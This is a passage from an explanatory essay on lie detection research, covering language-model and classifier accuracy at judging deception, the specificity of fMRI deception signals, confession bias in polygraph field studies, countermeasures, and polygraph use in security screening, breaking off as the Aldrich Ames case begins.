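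The passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. Accuracy varied modestly by theory, from 50.9% for the least accurate to 58.8% for Vrij's approach based on details and complications. But the choice of theory had a large effect on how often the models classified statements as true. They did so for 32% of statements with the verifiability approach and 88% with Levine's own truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest.

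In signal detection terms, the theories mostly moved the models' cutoff for calling a statement a lie and did little to help them tell lies from truths. The experiment is a limited test of the theories because the models saw only text, and several of the theories depend on faces or voices. GPT-4o and Llama 3, two of the four models tested, date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

### People and programs together

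Specially trained programs have done better than people in some direct comparisons. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment with transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Ordinary judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. A classifier using features chosen from theory reached 69.4%, and one using features found in the data reached 77.3%. However, accuracy in this field ranges from about 60% to 90%, and a classifier trained on one kind of statement often does poorly on another.

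Many people would want a human to make the final decision, particularly in a criminal case, but so far human involvement has tended to cancel the program's advantage. In an earlier experiment, a classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, and accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgments.

To study when people reject a program's advice, Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious program that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the more accurate program more often. But the higher the program's confidence in a verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when the verdict was deception. Their changes made the verdicts worse or had no effect. The researchers think people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone. That reluctance is sensible where a false accusation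 would do serious harm, even if it lowers accuracy in an experiment.

A program can apply the same standard to every statement, which is useful for sorting large numbers of insurance claims or reviews. But it can only work with what the speaker has said. The classifiers that reached 69% and 77% used interviews in which the interviewers had already asked questions that liars were unlikely to expect.

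## Whether any of these signals is a sign of lying itself

An interviewer has only a suspect's words and conduct to go on. Supporters of brain scans believe they have something better, because they measure the organ that produces the lie. Their argument runs like this:

1. Lying is a process in the brain.
2. Scanners measure processes in the brain.
3. So scanners measure lying more directly than any test of behavior can.

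Both premises are true, though a scanner tracks neurons only through changes in blood oxygen. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because remembering a birthday and worrying about a verdict are also processes in the brain. The argument also needs the premise that some pattern the scanner can measure occurs when people lie and not when they tell the truth.

According to the brain-imaging study *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures*, the field's founding assumption is that brain activity should differ between deception and truth-telling. This is weaker than assuming that the difference is a sign of lying itself. Most experiments do find a difference, but something else that distinguishes the lies from the truths could be causing it.

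A lie detector could work even if the pattern it measures also occurs without lying, as long as honest people rarely produce that pattern during a test. Similarly, a smoke alarm can't tell a house fire from burnt toast, but it works well in a bedroom because people rarely make toast there. However, innocent suspects also concentrate, recognize things and feel tempted to improve their stories.

### Reverse inference

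In neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process caused it. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, citing the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, warn that a person is not necessarily lying when the areas linked to lying become active. How strongly the activity suggests a lie also depends on how often it occurs during truthful answers. Suppose a region becomes active during 80% of lies. If it also becomes active during 60% of truthful answers, seeing it active multiplies the odds of a lie by only about 1.3. If it becomes active during 8% of truthful answers, the odds go up tenfold.

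To find out what a pattern means, researchers first have to scan people they already know are lying, either because they told them to lie or can check their answers against the facts. Brain imaging therefore still depends on outside evidence about who lied.

A scanner could still be more accurate than a human listener at judging whether new statements are lies. But the evidence for this would have to be a higher share of correct judgments, because measuring the brain does not itself show that a scanner is more accurate.

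Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, compare the problem with a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone rather than pregnancy itself. The test is very accurate in the general population but is unreliable in a group that includes people with certain cancers that raise the same hormone. Police suspects may resemble that group, since innocent suspects share many of a liar's mental processes.

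### Similar brain activity in people who weren't lying

Langleben's laboratory tested the missing premise early on, partly with money from No Lie MRI. In *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test* (Hakun, Seelig and colleagues, 2008), three women each wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and kept it in a pocket. In the scanner, they saw a series of numbers, denied having the one they had chosen and answered truthfully about the others. They then went through the same numbers without lying, only looking at them in one session and saying whether each was greater than 10 in another.

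When the women only looked at the numbers, the chosen number still produced more frontal and parietal activity than the other numbers, in a pattern "virtually identical" to the one for lying. The question about 10 disrupted this pattern in two of the women, leaving activity mainly in the left inferior frontal gyrus, on the lower side of the frontal lobe. In the third woman, all the regions still responded to the chosen number.

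The sample of three people was very small, and the lying session always came first, so the women may still have been thinking about their lies. Hakun and colleagues doubted that explanation because the pattern mostly disappeared in two of the women when they answered the question about 10. They suggested that the left inferior frontal gyrus might be a marker of deception or concealed information. But it was active while the women gave true answers to a trivial question, so it can't be a marker of lying alone, and its activity shows at most that a number still matters to the person.

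In a larger experiment, nobody gave a false answer. Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, analyzed scans of 23 people. Each had taken a jack of spades and a 20-euro note from an envelope, hidden them in a pocket, and been told not to reveal them. Each had also memorized a king of spades and a 100-euro note that the experimenter showed them openly. During the scan, the participants saw these four items mixed with eight others and pressed the same button every time to confirm that something had appeared.

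The memorized items still produced more activity than the others in frontal regions that earlier experiments had linked to lying. Gamer and colleagues attributed this to memory. Secrecy can't explain why the king and the 100-euro note stood out from the other items, since nobody was hiding them. The volunteers were keeping the jack and the 20-euro note secret, which might explain why their brains responded differently to those two items than to the king and the 100-euro note. Gamer and colleagues, however, think the volunteers had memorized the secret items more deeply.

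These results support the concealed information test, whose supporters claim only to detect recognition, but they seriously weaken the case for treating the same activity as a sign of lying. In Kozel's staged thefts, as in Langleben's first card experiment, the scans may have shown only that an object was familiar and important to the person.

Temptation can produce misleading activity too. *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (Greene and Paxton, 2009) examined whether honest people resist temptation or simply don't feel it. In the experiment, as described in Diagnostic Imaging's *fMRI proves honest people don’t even think about lying*, 35 people tried to predict computerized coin flips, winning money when right and losing it when wrong. In some rounds they recorded their predictions in advance. In others they kept their predictions private and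 reported afterwards whether they had been right, which let them cheat. The researchers told participants that the study was about paranormal powers and that the chance to cheat was an unintended side effect.

Greene and Paxton reported that the chance to cheat produced no extra brain activity in people who behaved honestly. This fits the assumption behind many of these tests that the truth is the natural answer. But people who behaved dishonestly had extra activity in prefrontal areas involved in self-control, both when they cheated and when they refrained.

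The National Academies guide notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether a person had lied in any particular round. But a reported loss was almost certainly true, because falsely reporting one would have cost the person money. In Medical Xpress' *Neuroimaging suggests that truthfulness requires no act of will for honest people* (2009), Greene said the activity in control regions was strongest when dishonest people "leave money on the table". A detector that treated this activity as a sign of lying could have flagged these people most strongly when they told the truth.

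Greene and Paxton think the dishonest players were trying to resist temptation and often failing. Their theory that honesty takes no effort covers only people who are consistently honest. National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* questions that distinction, but the dispute hardly matters for lie detection, because a court would want to know whether a witness lied, and a witness who is tempted to lie may still tell the truth.

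### A matched game without lies

Lee and colleagues designed a task that resembled lying in almost every respect but involved no lie. They scanned 40 people and analyzed the 33 whose choices varied enough to be worth predicting. Each person acted as a sender and saw two ways to divide money with another participant, the receiver. Option A might pay the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and option B the reverse. The receiver would choose an option based on the sender's message, without seeing the amounts.

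In the deception game, the sender could lie by saying "Option A will earn you more money than B", or tell the truth by saying the opposite. In the control game, the sender could only say "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same about B. Recommending A was just as selfish in this game, but it wasn't a lie. The researchers told senders that receivers took the suggested option about 78% of the time.

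Senders recommended the selfish option in 61.9% of control trials but only 54.6% of deception trials, so some were reluctant to lie for money they would have asked for openly. The people who lied most often were not necessarily the most selfish in the control game.

The researchers trained a classifier on scans from the deception game and always tested it on a person whose scans were not in the training data. Given one average image of a person's lies and one of their truths, it was right for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). For single messages, its AUC was only 0.566.

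They then applied the same classifier to the control game, where nobody had lied. It distinguished selfish from generous recommendations for 23 people (69.7%), with an AUC of 0.554 for single messages. Neither figure differed significantly from the one for the deception game, though with so few people, that doesn't prove the classifier did equally well on both. But it also did no better than chance at telling lies from selfish recommendations. Much of what it had learned was therefore something that lies and selfish choices have in common, such as weighing one's own gain against another person's.

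A signal of lying could still be mixed in with the rest. To look for one, Lee and colleagues forced the classifier to perform at chance on the control game while still predicting lies. The classifier gives each voxel a weight and adds up the weighted activity to get a score. Let **b** be the list of weights, and **c** a list showing how closely each voxel's activity goes with selfish choices in the control game. The adjusted weights are:

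**b′** = **b** − λ × [(**b** · **c**) ÷ (**c** · **c**)] × **c**

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers tuned λ, which sets how much to subtract, so that the score no longer predicted selfish choices in people the classifier had not seen.

In a simplified example of a brain with two voxels, **b** is (3, 1) and **c** is (1, 1), so **b** · **c** is 4 and **c** · **c** is 2. With λ at 1, the formula subtracts 2 from each weight and leaves (1, −1). A selfish choice that raises both voxels equally now has no effect on the score, because the two changes cancel out. A lie that raises the first voxel more than the second still raises the score. Removing every voxel that responds to selfishness would have removed both voxels and lost the signal of lying. Lee and colleagues tried that approach and two others, and none removed the shared signal without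 losing accuracy.

| What the classifier had to tell apart, one message at a time | AUC before the adjustment | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and truths | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Selfish and generous recommendations | 0.554 | About chance |
| Lies and selfish recommendations | About chance | 0.533 |

The last figure is the most important. It means that when the adjusted classifier compares a random lie with a random honest but selfish recommendation, it gives the lie the higher score about 53 times in 100. That is better than chance, so the scans did contain some information that distinguishes lies from honest selfishness, but the signal is about as weak as the typical behavioral cue to deception.

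Before the adjustment, the left occipital pole, a visual area at the back of the brain, had been one of the best predictors of lies. Afterward it no longer predicted them at all, while the superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the frontal lobe, kept some of its predictive power.

Lee and colleagues warn that the remaining signal may not be unique to deception. The deception game, unlike the control game, required senders to think about whether a message was true, so the classifier may be detecting that extra thinking. The control game also accounts only for what lies share with selfish choices, and can't rule out every other process that might accompany a lie.

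### Whether the volunteers were lying

According to the National Academies guide, legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that most of these studies don't detect lying at all, because the volunteers are doing what the researchers told them to do. If he is right, researchers have been calibrating their scanners on something other than lying.

One reply is that the two kinds of falsehood produce similar brain activity. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* cites a large analysis in which both instructed and spontaneous deception increased activity in the prefrontal cortex. But this is reverse inference again, because many demanding tasks increase activity there. The similarity may show only that both kinds of falsehood take effort.

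A better reply is to let people decide for themselves whether to lie. Greene and Paxton did this but could not tell which reported wins were false. Lee and colleagues could tell from the payoffs which messages were lies, but their senders had only two messages to choose from, which is very different from making up an alibi. Pardo's objection is therefore a serious problem for the older studies, including those behind the commercial scans, but it doesn't show that brain imaging could never detect lying.

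### Deceiving someone with a true statement

A sender can also deceive by telling the truth. A general might announce where the army will attack, expecting the enemy to assume it is a trick. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, studied this with 34 volunteers, who each played 90 rounds of a game like Lee's. The sender told a receiver that either "blue" or "red" would pay the receiver more, then predicted which color the receiver would choose. The researchers counted a true message as "sophisticated deception" if the sender expected the receiver to ignore it.

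When the players' interests conflicted, senders expected receivers to ignore 59% of their true messages. Across all the games, senders deceived 43% of the time if we count only false messages, and 66% if we also count true messages they expected receivers to ignore.

On average, both forms of deception produced more activity than plain truth-telling in several brain areas, including the right temporo-parietal junction, which people use to think about what others are thinking. Volz and colleagues concluded that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the statement is true. If so, a scanner might detect deception through true statements as well as lies, which an investigator could find more useful than detecting lies alone.

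The results don't quite support that conclusion, because the researchers inferred that senders who expected to be disbelieved were trying to deceive. In some rounds, the same color was better for both players, so the sender had nothing to gain from a true message that the receiver ignored. Yet senders expected receivers to ignore 32% of their true messages in those rounds. Some senders may have doubted that anyone would believe them. An innocent suspect who expects a skeptical detective not to believe him might show the same brain activity.

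The experiment also leaves out the kind of true statement that misled the lawyer in Bronston's case. The lawyer believed Bronston's answer and drew the wrong conclusion from it, whereas Volz's senders succeeded only if the other person didn't believe them.

### Bodily reactions and words

The polygraph has a similar problem. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* mentions that strong emotions in innocent people may lead to false positives. The comparison question serves the same purpose as Lee's control game, but it matches the question about the crime much less closely. Being accused of a murder differs in many ways from being asked about past fights, and an innocent person may react to any of those differences.

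The concealed information test is better controlled because its wrong options are as plausible as the correct one. It also relies on a more modest assumption, that people react more strongly to a detail they recognize.

A detailed story suggests that the speaker remembers something, but not that he is being honest about it. A liar can describe a real dinner and say it happened on another night, and an honest witness may give few details because he has forgotten most of what happened. The strategic use of evidence avoids this problem because it compares a suspect's statements with the evidence and doesn't depend on any inner sign of lying. An honest suspect may still contradict the evidence because he has forgotten something.

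### What experiment would settle the question

Lee's study is the best model so far, but researchers would need a separate control for each rival explanation of the signal:

| What the signal might really reflect | What volunteers would do without deceiving anyone |
|---|---|
| An object's importance to the person | Admit to having an object they had taken |
| Temptation | Turn down a chance to lie for money |
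| Self-interest | Openly ask for the larger share |
| Mental effort | Give a true answer that is hard to work out |
| Expecting disbelief | Tell the truth to someone who will probably doubt it |
| Saying something false | Read out a false sentence to someone who knows it is false |

In the deception condition, volunteers would choose whether to lie to a real person who didn't know the facts, and the researchers would have an independent record of the truth. They would fix the classifier in advance, test it on new people, and compare lies with each control separately, because a good average could hide a complete failure on one control. If the classifier scored lies no higher than resisted temptation, for example, it could not distinguish a liar from someone who was tempted but stayed honest. Adding misleading true statements like Bronston's would show whether the signal depends on false words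 or on the intention to deceive.

Brain stimulation could add evidence about causes. In *Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the heads of 15 volunteers during a card test. A pulse over the parietal cortex 240 milliseconds after a card appeared slowed instructed lies compared with truths, but pulses over two prefrontal sites had no detectable effect. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen describe an experiment in which stimulating a different part of the prefrontal cortex made people better at lying.

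Neither result shows that a region is specific to lying. Someone who lost all memory of yesterday could not lie about it convincingly, but could not tell the truth about it either. According to the card-test paper, performance still needs to be compared inside and outside a deceptive context. To show specificity, a pulse would have to disrupt lies but not equally difficult truthful answers.

Even a signal that passed all these tests might fail against some alternative that nobody thought to include. But a clear failure on any one of them would show that the signal is not specific to lying.

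## Whether laboratory accuracy survives real cases and uncooperative subjects

A lie detector could be useful even if its signal isn't unique to lying, as long as its verdicts are usually right in the cases where people rely on it. But most accuracy figures come from healthy volunteers who lied about something trivial and had little to lose. A murder suspect who is lying may have told the same false story for months and has a strong reason to want the test to fail.

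### How laboratory lies differ from real ones

People who expect the police to question them can practice their lies. In *Neural correlates of different types of deception* (2003), Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues compared lies that volunteers had memorized as part of a coherent story with lies they made up on the spot. The memorized lies produced less activity in all the brain regions linked to lying except an area at the front of the right frontal lobe involved in retrieving memories. In a separate experiment, volunteers who practiced lying learned to do it as quickly as telling the truth.

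If a scanner detects lies by the effort they take, liars who rehearse will be harder to catch. Rehearsal is less effective against a recognition test, because a burglar who has memorized a false alibi still remembers what he stole.

Real cases also involve stronger feelings than laboratory experiments in which people lie about a playing card. A man describing how he found his wife's body may need more self-control to tell the truth than another suspect needs to repeat a practiced lie. A test that measures effort or self-control could then misclassify the true statement as a lie, and researchers have seen this kind of error in tests that measure brain waves.

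In most scanning experiments, researchers tell volunteers when to lie, and the volunteers have little reason to think anyone will catch them. Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, changed both conditions. Volunteers stole earphones or a memory stick and were told they could keep it if an interrogator couldn't tell whether they had taken anything. Nobody told them to lie. In the scanner, they wore fake polygraph sensors and heard announcements that the "lie detector" was on or off. One volunteer admitted the theft within the first few questions and another fell asleep, which left 17.

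In the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus, lies produced extra activity only when the volunteers thought the detector was on. A person's beliefs about a test may therefore change the brain activity the test measures. The evidence is fairly weak, because the sample was small and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons across the brain. Still, examiners usually assure suspects that the machine works, so a detector developed on volunteers who did not believe this may rely on the wrong pattern. Lies also activated the right amygdala, a region important for emotion. In Langleben's first card experiment, by contrast, the regions linked to anxiety were not notably more active during lies.

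Criminal suspects also differ from the typical volunteer. Antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of deceit and disregard for others, is far more common among prisoners than in the general population. When researchers scanned offenders with this disorder, a large share of them did not show the usual frontal activity while lying on instruction. A group average can hide these exceptions. *Functional MRI analysis of deception among people with antisocial personality disorders* (2012) compared lies and truths in 32 such offenders and still found differences in familiar regions, including the left anterior cingulate and both sides of the prefrontal cortex.

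Kyoto University's *Psychopaths cheat* (2019) describes an experiment with 67 male prisoners who reported the results of coin tosses themselves and so could cheat. According to *Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making*, those with higher psychopathy scores had less activity in that region when they made dishonest choices, which helped explain why they cheated more quickly. The researchers infer that these men felt relatively little conflict about being dishonest. Since Langleben's first experiment linked lying to the anterior cingulate cortex, a detector that relies on signs of conflict might miss some of the most habitual liars. But the experiment did not measure how often a detector would misclassify them.

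### A staged sabotage

Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009) tested their method in a more realistic case in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*. They recruited adults from the community and randomly assigned them to commit a staged crime or not. The guilty group stole and damaged compact discs that held incriminating video footage, and picked up an envelope from a researcher. The innocent group did none of this.

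In the scanner, all participants had to say that they had picked up the envelope but had not sabotaged the footage. The guilty group therefore lied about the sabotage, while the innocent group truthfully denied it but lied about the envelope.

Everyone also took the ring-and-watch test, and the method picked the right object for 25 of 36 people, or 69%. Kozel and colleagues called these 25 the "Validated Group" and used them to measure accuracy on the sabotage. The scoring software reached a verdict on 24 of them:

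| | Flagged as lying about the sabotage | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (9 people) | 9 | 0 |
| Innocent (15 people) | 10 | 5 |

The method correctly identified all of the guilty people but also misidentified 67% of the innocent people as guilty. Only 14 of the 24 verdicts, or 58%, were correct.

The earlier ring-and-watch accuracy figures of about 90% did not reveal this problem because nobody in those experiments was innocent. The experiments therefore could not show whether the test can clear an innocent suspect, as it must in a real case.

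Excluding the 11 people who had failed the first stage also made the method look more practical than it was. A police force using the same procedure would have to exclude nearly a third of its suspects before asking them about the crime.

Even the 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the software flagged 19 of the 24 people. Picking 19 at random would have included all nine guilty people about 7% of the time. Taken at face value, the results mean a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. If half of the suspects are guilty, a flagged suspect has a 60% chance of being guilty.

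Kozel and colleagues concluded that the scan could help rule suspects out, though not rule them in. That would follow if the scan caught every guilty person, but a test that caught only 72% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching nine out of nine. With a 72% detection rate, 28% of guilty people would pass, compared with 33% of innocent people, so passing would be almost no evidence of innocence. An expert witness in the *Semrau* case acknowledged "a huge false positive problem", according to Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases*.

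### Why confessions hide a test's mistakes

Polygraph studies of real suspects can also be misleading, because researchers have relied mostly on confessions to find out who lied, and suspects who fail the test are more likely to confess.

The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. Suppose that 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass:

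| | Failed | Passed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

Researchers who study only suspects who confessed would report a sensitivity of 86%, although the test catches 67% of all guilty suspects. They would leave out the 230 guilty suspects who did not confess, 90 of whom passed the test.

Relying on confessions can also hide errors about innocent people. Researchers often classify a suspect as innocent because someone else has confessed. But if an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may stop looking for other suspects, so the real culprit never confesses and nobody discovers the mistake.

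Iacono illustrated an extreme form of this problem in a 1991 thought experiment, which Honts and Steven Thurber quote in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). He imagined 800 crimes with two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent, and a polygraph no better than a coin toss. The police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and they test the second suspect only if the first one passes. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

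- In the 400 cases where the police test the guilty suspect first, 200 guilty suspects fail and 40 of them confess.
- In the other 400 cases, 200 innocent suspects pass, so the police go on to test their guilty counterparts. Of these, 100 fail and 20 confess.

The confessions confirm the guilt of 60 people, all of whom failed the test, and the innocence of 20 others, all of whom passed. A study of these 80 people would find the coin toss 100% accurate.

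Honts and Thurber call the assumptions unrealistic. They argue that police often test every suspect, that guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, and that other evidence can settle a case. In a 1996 study, Honts found no difference in accuracy between cases confirmed by confessions and cases confirmed by other evidence. In *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (2002), Krapohl, Shull and Ryan used a sample of 3,349 US Army examinations and found no significant difference in test results between guilty suspects who confessed and those whom investigators caught in other ways.

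These findings suggest the bias may be smaller than in the invented examples. But neither study can include guilty suspects who passed the test and were never caught. Investigators may also have found the other evidence because a failed test encouraged them to keep looking.

Honts and Thurber also cite a review of 215 exonerations in cases that involved polygraph tests. Before trial, 44 innocent people had passed and 23 had failed. This is evidence that the test does better than a coin toss, but it still failed about a third of these 67 people. Such cases are probably not typical, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Iacono argues that a study based on confessions could give even a useless test a perfect score, and his argument doesn't depend on the polygraph being useless.

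A cleverer method is to test two people who contradict each other, so that one must be lying. If the test has accuracy *a* for each person and the two results are independent, one person will pass and the other fail in *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of the pairs. With 90% accuracy, this would happen in 82% of pairs. Researchers can estimate accuracy from the share of pairs with one pass and one fail, without knowing who lied. Honts and colleagues found two studies that tested people in pairs, and both gave results at least as good as the average field study.

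This is probably the supporters' best evidence from real cases. Its weakness is that it assumes the two results are independent. An examiner who knows that the first person failed may expect the second to pass and conduct the interview accordingly.

The concealed information test missed far more guilty suspects in the two Israeli police studies than in most laboratory experiments. Ben-Shakhar points out that the examiners gave it right after a comparison question test, which may have dulled the suspects' reactions.

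### Whether higher stakes make the polygraph more accurate

Many supporters argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy, because a suspect facing prison should react more strongly to the crucial question than a student who might lose a small prize. In the pooled data of Honts and colleagues, accuracy rose with the stakes and was highest in real cases.

The National Research Council found no compelling theory or clear evidence that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy for motivated people, and judged that the studies overestimate it. An innocent suspect has a lot at stake too, so fear may strengthen his reaction to the accusation as much as it strengthens a liar's.

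The data from Honts and colleagues also support their case less than they first appear to. When they analyzed the experiments separately, offering an incentive made no statistically significant difference. The trend therefore depends heavily on the field studies, where relying on confessions may have inflated accuracy.

Higher stakes are more likely to help the concealed information test. Motivated volunteers were easier to detect with it, and fear alone should not make someone respond differently to the correct option than to the others.

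### Countermeasures

Suspects have good reason to try to beat a test. In the experiment by Sip and colleagues, 8 of the 17 volunteers said they had tried some strategy to avoid detection, even though only a small gadget was at stake.

Countermeasures can greatly reduce the accuracy of lie detection by brain scan. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis and his colleagues used fMRI to detect concealed information in individual volunteers, with 100% accuracy when people cooperated and 33% when they used countermeasures. In early experiments at Anthony Wagner's laboratory at Stanford University, a classifier's accuracy fell from well above chance to chance when people tried to conceal what they remembered.

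Brain-wave tests are also vulnerable to countermeasures. In 2004 Rosenfeld and his colleagues reported that a P300 test using six details of a mock crime detected 82% of guilty people who cooperated, but only 18% of those who used countermeasures. When the test used a single detail, countermeasures reduced detection from 92% to 50%.

Rosenfeld responded by redesigning the test. In the older version, the person has to decide whether each item is a target as soon as it appears. In the newer one, the complex trial protocol, the person first sees a crime detail or an irrelevant item and presses a button just to acknowledge it, then does the target task about a second later. In the first experiments, published in 2008, this version detected more than 90% of people even when they used countermeasures, and unusually slow responses helped to reveal who was using them. This improved on the older test,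 but the results cover only the countermeasures that the researchers tried.

The polygraph is also vulnerable to countermeasures. In a 1994 experiment by Honts and two colleagues, about half of the guilty volunteers who had received brief training beat the comparison question test. Ben-Shakhar reports that several studies have found the concealed information test vulnerable too. Honts and colleagues accept the laboratory findings but say there is only anecdotal evidence on how often suspects use countermeasures in real cases and how well they work.

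Officials told a National Research Council committee that relevant information about polygraph countermeasures was classified as secret, so several members obtained security clearances. Officials at the CIA and the Defense Department's polygraph institute then told them that no completed studies existed at that classification level. The Council could not determine whether examiners who look for countermeasures can spot them, or whether innocent people can use them to improve their chances of passing.

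The possibility of countermeasures is not enough reason to reject a test, since police still collect fingerprints even though criminals can wear gloves. How serious a threat countermeasures are depends on how easy they are to learn and who is likely to use them. They are a greater threat when the subject is a trained spy than when the subject is a burglar questioned the morning after the crime. Interview methods are also vulnerable, because a liar who knows that analysts look for details and complications can invent some. The strategic use of evidence may be harder to defeat, as long as the suspect doesn't know what the police have found.

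### A field trial that both sides could accept

The National Research Council examined 194 studies of the polygraph and found no field experiments, in which researchers deliberately vary some part of real examinations. It suggested what one might look like. A trial that built on its ideas could work as follows:

1. Before the trial, supporters and critics agree on the questions, the scoring rule and the cutoff. They also agree to report every inconclusive result and every withdrawal.
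2. Researchers enroll suspects in cases where independent evidence is likely to arrive later, such as DNA results that a laboratory has not yet finished.
3. They randomly assign each suspect to one of the rival tests, or to a sham version in which the examiner unknowingly sees another person's polygraph chart. The sham shows how much of the accuracy comes from the interview and how much from the recordings.
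4. They seal the results, so that a failed test can't lead to an interrogation or change the course of the investigation.
5. Investigators pursue every case with equal effort, and a panel that doesn't know the test results decides who lied.

The study would use real suspects instead of students, as supporters want, and verdicts that the test had not influenced, as critics want. Some cases would remain unresolved, so the researchers would have to show how much the accuracy figures could change depending on whether those suspects were guilty or innocent.

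Sealing the results creates the greatest ethical difficulty because it makes the test much less realistic. Suspects who are told that nobody will act on the results have less to fear than in an ordinary examination. Researchers could preserve that fear by letting suspects believe that the results count, but they would then be deceiving people who may be in custody and whose consent is already doubtful.

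Police agencies that trust the polygraph might also think it wrong to ignore a dangerous suspect's failed test. The National Research Council notes that medical researchers have overcome similar objections, but accepts that the problems may be insurmountable in polygraph research. A guilty suspect has a good reason to refuse the test or drop out, unlike a patient in a drug trial, who usually wants the treatment to work.

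The Council also suggested sending trained actors to take polygraph tests as if they were applying for sensitive jobs. The researchers, but not the examiners, would know which actors were lying. However, the actors' careers would not depend on the results.

A simpler proposal was for examiners to log in detail, during routine tests, whether each admission came before, during or after the test and whether the examiner had just accused the person of lying. Researchers could then separate confessions the test helped produce from those it did not, without withholding results from the police. The Council found no research of this kind in the public literature.

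## Security screening, where liars are rare

A detective who arranges a polygraph test usually has a crime to ask about and some reason to suspect the person being tested. A security agency that tests its whole staff has no particular crime or suspect in mind. It wants to know whether any of several thousand employees has ever done something seriously wrong, and nearly all of them have not.

Without a known incident, the examiner has to ask about whole categories of behavior. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may have no clear answer for someone who once grumbled to her husband about a project. The National Research Council pointed out that two employees with the same minor lapse on their conscience may understand such a question differently and react differently. Testing job applicants also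 requires inferring what people might do later, such as spying, from what they have done, such as taking drugs. The Council found no plausible theory connecting the two.

A recognition test usually can't help either, because it requires facts about a particular event. The Council described one kind of exception it called focused screening. In late 2001, for example, American forces were holding hundreds of detainees in Afghanistan, perhaps a sizable share of them members of Al Qaeda. Interrogators could have tested whether a detainee recognized the layout of a training camp that few outsiders had seen.

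Almost no research measures how accurate the polygraph is in ordinary screening. All 57 studies the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, although four simulated screening by asking general questions after a staged incident. The Council found only one relevant field study of real screening. That study had flaws, and its results were consistent with the expectation that the polygraph does worse in screening than in investigations.

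### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening involves, the Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the test an AUC of 0.90, which it considered better than the polygraph could achieve in practice, and worked out the results for two cutoffs:

| | Cutoff that catches most spies | Cutoff that spares most innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
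| Innocent employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a flagged employee is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

At the first cutoff, the agency flags 200 innocent people for every spy it catches. At the second, it flags only 41 people but misses most of the spies. In a criminal investigation where half of the suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed the same test would be guilty, depending on the cutoff.

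With the second cutoff, passing the test also lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.08%. Yet the Council found that many security officials believed passing clears a person of suspicion.

A modestly better test would not solve the problem. To catch eight spies with only eight false alarms, a test could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,250 innocent employees. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the agency must investigate everyone the test flags or leave them under suspicion. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, according to a commission whose findings the Council describes. Some of the officers involved were effectively suspended for years.

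Agencies seem to have responded by flagging very few people. The Defense Department recorded significant reactions or substantive admissions from 290 people, or 3%, in one set of 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Council cites. If the test's AUC in screening is 0.80 and the scores follow bell curves, a cutoff that flags 3% of innocent employees would catch only about a quarter of the spies. The Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests during 15 years of spying, even without countermeasures.

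The Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use" in screening federal employees. It said that agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Congress told the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to redesign its polygraph program in light of the review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The department stopped testing applicants and employees unless it had a specific cause, but refused to give up the polygraph altogether, according to *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Defense Department, by contrast, more than doubled its testing in a decade to over 43,000 tests a year,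 most of them for screening, according to FAS (2012).

### The spy who passed twice

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. Soviet authorities soon arrested and executed several of the CIA's most important sources. On May 2, 1986, before sending Ames to Rome, the CIA gave him a routine polygraph test, his first in ten years. A Senate report, available from FAS, describes the case.

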